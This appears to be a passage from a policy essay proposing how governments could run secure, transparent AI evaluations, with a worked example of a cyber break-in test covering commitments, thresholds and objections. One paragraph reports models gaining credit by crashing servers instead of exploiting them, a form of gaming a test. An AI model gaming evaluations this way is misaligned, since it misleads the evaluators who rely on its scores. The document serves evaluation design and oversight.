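A foreign government can't run a secret test without a copy of the questions, and every copy increases the risk of a leak. If each of the ten members of the international network had an independent 3% chance of leaking the questions in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%. Each country could instead write its own questions to a shared public specification. One leak would then spoil only one set, but the work would cost more and the countries' scores would be harder to compare.

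The public's interest in learning about failures conflicts with companies' interest in secrecy, and sometimes with safety. Even if the tester withholds the prompts that caused the failures, companies may want time to fix a problem before it is made public. A short, fixed delay is reasonable, but an open-ended one would let a company release its next model before the public learned about the failures of the last one.

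### One cyber evaluation from start to finish

Suppose several governments want to know which AI models can break into a company's computer network without human help. A non-profit host runs the test, funded by a levy on all large developers. Combining all the steps in this example is a proposal. In the table, "committed" means the host has published a file's fingerprint, so it can't change the file unnoticed.

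| Stage | Public | Committed | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for comments, months 1–2 | Draft criteria, funders, comments and answers | Nothing yet | Attack details in comments |
| Attack on the test, months 3–4 | Scoring software, practice networks, bounties paid | Nothing yet | Networks for the real test |
| Commitment, month 5 | Final criteria and rule for choosing models | Test networks and the log of choices | Contents of those files |
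| Testing, month 6 | Names of models and testers | Full logs | Model weights and contents of the logs |
| Report, month 7 | Scores, settings, costs, failures, list of what is withheld | Evidence for withheld findings | Working attacks, trade secrets |
| Objections, months 7–11 | Objections, answers, corrected scores | Reserve networks | Confidential attachments |
| Retirement, month 12 | Most test files and the log of choices | Files still too dangerous to release | Contents of those files |

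The draft counts a model as dangerous if it takes over at least a fifth of 20 simulated networks with ordinary defences. During the call for comments, a company objects that 20 is too few. A model that can break into only 10% of such networks would reach the threshold by luck about 13% of the time. The host publishes the objection, accepts it and raises the number of networks to 60, which cuts that chance to about 1.5%. A model with a true rate of 30% would still reach the threshold about 97% of the time. The change triples the cost of running the test.

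**Attack on the test.** The host pays anyone who can make the scoring software record a break-in that did not happen. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI found that models got credit for crashing a server instead of exploiting its flaw in at least 4.8% of runs on one of CAISI's hacking tests. At that rate, 60 runs would contain about three false successes, enough to raise a model's count from nine successes to the threshold of twelve.

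The host commits to its test networks before choosing among them. It builds 120, publishes a fingerprint of each, then uses a public lottery to choose 60 and keeps the rest in reserve. It logs every network it drops and why. If an intelligence agency suggests changes, the host announces how many it accepted and how many it rejected. Security-cleared experts from several countries see the details and may publish a dissent.

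The host tests every model, wherever it comes from, that scores above a set level on a public hacking benchmark. Companies supply versions with the safeguards off, because the test measures what a model can do. If a company refuses, the host says so in its report. Two institutes from different countries run the test separately, on machines cut off from the internet. For closed models, they use a double-blind arrangement where they can.

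Suppose a model breaks into 15 of the 60 networks, which crosses the threshold. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 37%, and the host publishes that range in its report along with the verdict. The company has two weeks to correct errors and request redactions, but it can't veto the report. If the model found an unknown flaw in real software, the host tells the software's maker first and sets a date for releasing the details.

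**Objections.** The host answers each objection publicly within 30 days. If a network turns out to be faulty, the host replaces it with one from the reserve, reruns the models and publishes the old and new scores.

The host retires the test after a year, or sooner if the questions leak, more than a tenth of the networks prove faulty, or every leading model breaks into more than 90% of the networks. It then releases the files, except any that may still help attackers, so that anyone can check them against the fingerprints. It shows the withheld files only to inspectors from governments that distrust one another, and publishes how many there are.
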